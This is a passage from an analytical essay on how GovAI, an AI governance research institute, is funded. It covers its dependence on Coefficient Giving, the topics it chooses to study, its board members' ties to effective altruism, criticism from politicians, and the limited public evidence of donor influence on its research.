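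A harder problem is that GovAI's donors could all become poorer at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." Stan was writing about the field, with the research group Redwood Research as the main example, but the same reasoning applies to GovAI to the extent that its donors' wealth depends on Anthropic. If GovAI replaced some of Coefficient Giving's money with gifts from Anthropic employees, it would have more donors but might be even more exposed to one company's share price. A smaller grant from a foundation with no AI shares could do more to protect its budget.

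### The choice of topics

Critics have complained for years that money from effective altruists leads the whole field to focus on distant catastrophes. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that effective altruism and longtermism (the view that we should give great weight to the long-term future) "receive outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. In Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on existential danger would lead lawmakers to neglect the bias, misinformation, and copyright and privacy problems that AI already causes. Both criticisms concern the field rather than GovAI.

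Coefficient Giving has a clear preference. In its call for proposals, it excluded AI governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks." It wanted work in six areas: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis and threat modeling. It also said that many strong applicants would probably disagree with its staff.

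GovAI's output is broader than that list. GovAI listed 28 papers and reports and eight shorter pieces for 2025. Going by their titles, nine of the 36 are about economics, including jobs, the productivity of lawyers, export promotion and sharing the wealth from AI. Only three are mainly about biological or chemical risks. In one of the nine, Amelia Michael compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data center in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found similar totals. A donor's fear of catastrophe seems unlikely to have produced that study.

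But this breadth depends heavily on Sam Manning, who wrote or co-wrote eight of the nine economics pieces. Without him, GovAI's list would look much more like its funder's. Most of the other titles cover subjects such as AI companies' safety frameworks, the regulation of leading developers and the governance of AI agents, and no title is about bias, copyright or privacy. In 2025, GovAI set up a threat modeling team, which planned to publish work on cybercrime, chemical attacks and attacks on the electrical grid. GovAI also planned to expand its economics team.

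None of this shows that the funder steered GovAI. GovAI began in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy's first recorded grant for its research, and it started from the premise that AI would transform the world. Open Philanthropy probably chose GovAI because its researchers already cared about the same things. But choosing whom to fund can have much the same effect on the field as a whole as telling people what to study, because groups with other interests stay small.

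GovAI's money is mostly general support, which protects its independence because it doesn't need Coefficient Giving's permission to study data centers. But it does need further grants, and in the call for proposals Coefficient Giving wrote that it expects the future plans of groups receiving general support to "closely align" with their past successes. It also asked applicants to explain how the money would help reduce catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy made seven awards to GovAI between October 2024 and June 2025, so funding decisions were frequent.

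### One network, many voices

Suppose an official consults five institutes about a proposed rule and all five support it. Their agreement is strong evidence if they reached their views independently, but weaker if the same funder picked all five partly for their outlook. If the correlation between any two opinions is 0.5, five opinions carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure for AI policy institutes.

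Politico's article is the best-known account of how far Open Philanthropy's money reached. Open Philanthropy had funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Politico said the funder had "effectively created." It had also given over $15 million to the think tank RAND in 2023 and $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) since 2019. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said "it's all kind of hidden" and feared that lawmakers would adopt policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them.

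The article does not mention GovAI, and what it found about Horizon or RAND is not evidence about GovAI's conduct.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it funded many groups that "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks" and that it had played no active role in screening or placing Horizon's fellows. RAND and CSET told Politico that their funders did not control their research. These are good answers to the charge that Open Philanthropy gives orders, but weaker ones to the charge that it selects people who already agree with it. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said the program valued ideological diversity.

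The attacks grew more political in 2025 and 2026:

- David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex," as Fortune (2025) reported. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to a small circle.
- Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported accusations that groups linked to Moskovitz were fueling a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy.
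- Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar claim about Anthropic's allies.

All three criticize the network as a whole, and they are right that many of these groups share funders. Sacks goes much further and treats shared funding as proof of a plot, but people have plenty of their own reasons to distrust AI. A funder that looks for groups it agrees with would also end up with grantees who sound coordinated, even if they never spoke to each other.

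### Ties on the board

GovAI is connected to this network through its people as well as its funding. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, was a GovAI affiliate when GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, and some of GovAI's 2024 fellows went on to RAND. Most of GovAI's board members have some connection to its funders or to effective altruism.

| Board member | Connection |
|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra (left in 2024) | Worked at Open Philanthropy while she was on the board |
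| Helen Toner | Used to work at Open Philanthropy; now interim head of CSET |
| Toby Ord | Helped to start effective altruism and founded Giving What We Can |
| Tasha McCauley | Former trustee of Effective Ventures in the UK; had a part-time post at RAND in 2024 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 |
| Jeffrey Ding | No obvious connection to the donors; a former GovAI affiliate |

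Cotra's position was the most awkward because she worked for GovAI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, while sitting on GovAI's advisory board. Open Philanthropy made its May 2023 award during that time. GovAI's recusal rule would probably have covered any decision about that money. When she left, GovAI thanked her for her service but didn't say whether such a decision had come up.

The board is a little more independent now. No current employee of Coefficient Giving sits on it, and GovAI considered dozens of candidates before inviting Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh to join. But four of the five current members still have some link to the donors or the movement. These links make it less likely that a board member will question an assumption GovAI shares with its funders, though they don't show that anyone has acted improperly.

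### How concentrated the field's funding is

GovAI could diversify its funding more easily if there were many large funders to ask. Rough public estimates suggest that there were very few in 2025, but that the number is starting to grow.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
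| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Smaller funders add less than $50 million in either year. Coefficient Giving's share would therefore fall from almost three quarters in 2025 to about 56% in 2026, even though its giving would more than double.

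The 2025 share is fairly reliable. It falls to about 70% using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, which may leave out some governance grants because Coefficient Giving describes it as covering technical safety, security and field-building. The 2026 share is much less certain. The estimate for Longview is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

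A longer list of funders can also exaggerate how many independent sources there are. Lightcone Commons, a grant program that launched in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, is one funder with several donors behind it. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Up to about 80% of that still came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

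### Whether other money would be better

Defenders of philanthropic funding often point to the alternatives, such as company money, which would bring an obvious conflict of interest. GovAI currently refuses corporate donations for this reason. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Those groups campaign rather than do research, but the sum shows how much the industry will spend to influence regulation.

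Government money has its own problems. In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department to ask whether GovAI had registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). US law requires some groups that do political work for foreign governments or organizations to register. Cruz pointed to GovAI's meetings with US policymakers, its comments to federal agencies and a San Francisco conference it hosted with the UK's AI Safety Institute.

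Cruz's attack is the one that singles out GovAI, and it has nothing to do with effective altruist donors. He complained that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" such as unemployment and inequality, which is close to the opposite of Raji's complaint about the field. He also called GovAI's US branch a "shell subsidiary," but GovAI says the US organization controls the UK one. FedScoop described the letter as a request for information to help with an investigation, so it is not a finding that GovAI broke the law. The law Cruz cited covers groups that a foreign principal finances "in major part," so a large British government grant would have given him a stronger case.

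Berger makes a more positive argument for philanthropy. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donors can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He thinks philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong ethical case but might never win a majority vote. He also acknowledged that the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage" and said many of his staff come from outside the movement.

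GovAI tries to influence public policy, where majorities are supposed to count. If most voters wouldn't choose a cause, it is fair to ask why a billionaire's support should make officials more receptive to it. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a July 2026 discussion of this subject with Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy's place in a democracy.

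The comparison with companies and governments also makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because GovAI could keep refusing corporate money and still seek grants from foundations outside effective altruism. Even two or three such donors, each paying 10% of the budget, would make it easier for GovAI to publish something its main funder disliked.

### Evidence of influence on research

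The clearest evidence of influence would be a grant agreement that let a funder approve drafts, a funder's message asking for a different conclusion, or a former researcher's statement that GovAI had dropped a project to please a donor. No such evidence has become public. This is only moderately reassuring, because outsiders can't read the grant agreements and a researcher who avoids a topic leaves no record.

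If GovAI took up new subjects soon after Coefficient Giving announced an interest in them, that could be indirect evidence of the funder's influence. In 2025 GovAI did more work on American competitiveness and on how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs. That work fits the Trump administration's AI Action Plan better than it fits Coefficient Giving's list. The new threat modeling team fits the list very well, but it also fits what GovAI has worked on for years. We can't tell from topics alone whether a funder influenced GovAI's research or simply agreed with it.

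A more useful check is whether people with different funders reach the same conclusions. GovAI has done something a little like this for one study. Luca Righetti estimated that if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make and use a virus as complex as influenza, the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, though all the forecasts were very uncertain. If Righetti had exaggerated the risk to suit a donor, reviewers without ties to that donor would probably have given lower numbers. But GovAI doesn't say in its summary who funds the reviewers, and nobody seems to have run a comparable check across GovAI's research.
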